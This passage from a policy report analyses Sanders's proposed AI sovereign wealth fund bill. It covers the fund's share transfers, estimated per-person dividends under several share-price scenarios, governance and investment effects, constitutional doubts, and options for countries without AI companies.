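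Each company would pay by issuing new shares to the fund. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The loss would fall mostly on the rich, because the top tenth of Americans own 93 percent of shares, as Gardels notes. If Americans owned all the companies in that proportion, a $7 trillion transfer would cost each person in the other nine tenths about $1,600 on average and give them a stake worth about $20,600.

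#### The dividend

Sanders estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average value over the year. The table divides that whole amount among an assumed 340 million people, without subtracting running costs, although Congress could also spend it on health care, education or housing.

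| Share prices | Average value of the fund | 5% payout | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Sanders estimates | $7.00 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| Fall by a quarter halfway through the year | $6.13 trillion | $306 billion | $901 |
| A quarter lower all year | $5.25 trillion | $263 billion | $772 |

A fall of a quarter would be mild if the boom collapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) compares AI spending with the canal, railway and dot-com booms, which ended in sharp corrections. The Nasdaq index fell by more than three quarters after its 2000 peak. A fall of three quarters would cut Sanders's dividend to $257.

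Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it couldn't lose money it had invested, but the public would still get less than Sanders estimates. In the last row of the table, the public's stake is worth $1.75 trillion less than his estimate, and a family of four receives about $1,000 a year less.

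It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects it to come from company dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI firms are unprofitable. For the fund to receive $350 billion from half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because the other half would go to private owners. If the companies were worth 30 times their annual profits, those profits would be about $467 billion. Paying out all of that would give the fund $233 billion, or $686 a person, and leave the companies with no profits to invest. Roll Call reports that the fund would not be allowed to sell shares to make up the difference, but the bill's wording is that no payment "shall require the sale" of shares, which may leave room for voluntary sales.

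The same money would provide much larger payments if it went only to people without work. A payout of $350 billion could give each American $1,029, or give 17 million unemployed people just over $20,000 each. Sanders argues that everyone deserves a return because AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. That argument supports shared ownership, but $1,029 would replace little of a bookkeeper's lost $40,000 salary.

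#### Control and investment

The president would nominate a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint company directors, who could put worker welfare, public safety and other public goals ahead of profit. Sanders wants the public to be able to block harmful decisions, including ones that might cause widespread job losses. But blocking profitable decisions could lower the dividend, so the commission would sometimes have to choose between protecting workers and paying citizens.

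The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that giving the government a role on company boards would create perverse incentives and that the tax would probably reach well beyond the industry's leaders. The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies, but the commission would still appoint directors at all of them.

The bill could also discourage investment, because the tax applies again whenever a company issues more shares. For every share it sold to an investor, the company would have to give the fund one free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first transfer, with the fund and private owners each holding $50 billion. It raises $10 billion for a data centre that turns out to be worth what it cost. The new investors own $10 billion of the company, but the fund's stake rises to $55 billion and the original owners' stake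 falls to $45 billion. The data centre would have to be worth $20 billion for the original owners to break even. Many companies would borrow instead or invest less.

The tax would apply equally to shares given to employees, making it more expensive to reward staff with stock. Companies might try to move abroad, but Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says the tax would still apply if their managers stayed in the United States or most of their shareholders remained the same. Those rules would do less to stop new companies from starting elsewhere.

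#### Legal doubts and prospects

The Congressional Research Service says affected companies or their shareholders may challenge the law's constitutionality, but it doesn't name the grounds. One likely argument is that the government would be taking private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. Supporters could answer that the bill imposes a tax, which needs no compensation. Opponents might then call it a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The courts have never ruled on a federal tax quite like this one.

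Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026. Roll Call judged at the time that it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, but Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that he has discussed voluntary ones.

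### How soon the money would arrive

The table gives rough timings once a law is in place and shows how well each tool would work if AI left few paid jobs.

| Tool | Time to first benefit | If AI leaves few jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Weeks | Works if payments can continue for years |
| Wage insurance | When a displaced worker starts a new job | Helps few people |
| Retention credits | Within a year | Preserve jobs only at a rising cost |
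| Training | Months or years | Helps only where employers still need people |
| Stronger bargaining power | The next pay agreement | Weakens as employers need fewer workers |
| Basic income | Months | Works if governments can tax profits |
| Capital accounts | Years or decades | Work only with large deposits |
| Public wealth fund | When its companies pay dividends | Works if the public owns a large share |

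If AI advanced slowly, wage insurance and training could help many people into new jobs, and capital accounts would have time to grow. If it advanced fast, governments would first need systems that can pay people within weeks, which they could later use to distribute a basic income or a fund's dividend.

A public fund would also pay the most if AI replaced much of the workforce, as workers fear, and made AI companies far more valuable. If those companies doubled in value, Sanders's payout would rise to about $2,060 a person. If AI disappointed investors instead, the payout would fall, but fewer people would have lost their jobs to AI. The fund would protect people poorly if AI displaced many workers but competition kept the companies' profits low. Most of the gains would then go to customers through lower prices, and a government would have to tax income or spending more broadly to help people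 without work.

### Countries without AI companies

Only 52 percent of the world's people have any form of social protection, according to International Labour Organization data cited by Anthropic. Many governments would therefore have to build a payment system before they could replace lost income. Anthropic recommends that they invest now in identity records and digital payments. The Kenyan basic income trial paid people through their mobile phones, which shows that delivery can be fairly simple in a poor country, but the money came from foreign donors.

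A country can tax what its own people and businesses spend on AI, even if it can't transfer half the shares of a foreign company. Anthropic lists such a tax among possible sources of revenue. Suppose a country of 50 million people spends $1 billion a year on foreign AI services. A 10 percent tax would raise at most $100 million, or $2 a person, and would make AI more expensive in a place that may already use little of it. Taxing the profits of local firms that use AI could raise more if AI made them much more productive.

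Countries with savings can buy shares in AI companies, as Norway's fund does. In 2026 Britain launched a £500 million fund, about £7 a person, to invest in its own AI startups. Poor countries rarely have the money to do either. Sanders's bill would also make foreign investors' holdings less valuable, because issuing new shares to the American fund would halve a foreign pension fund's stake in the same company.

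The bill says AI's wealth "must benefit humanity", but its payments would go only to Americans. OpenAI likewise says solutions must ultimately be global, though its proposals focus mostly on the United States. If the profits end up mainly in one or two countries, sharing them more widely would require those countries to give some of the money away or let others tax a share of it.
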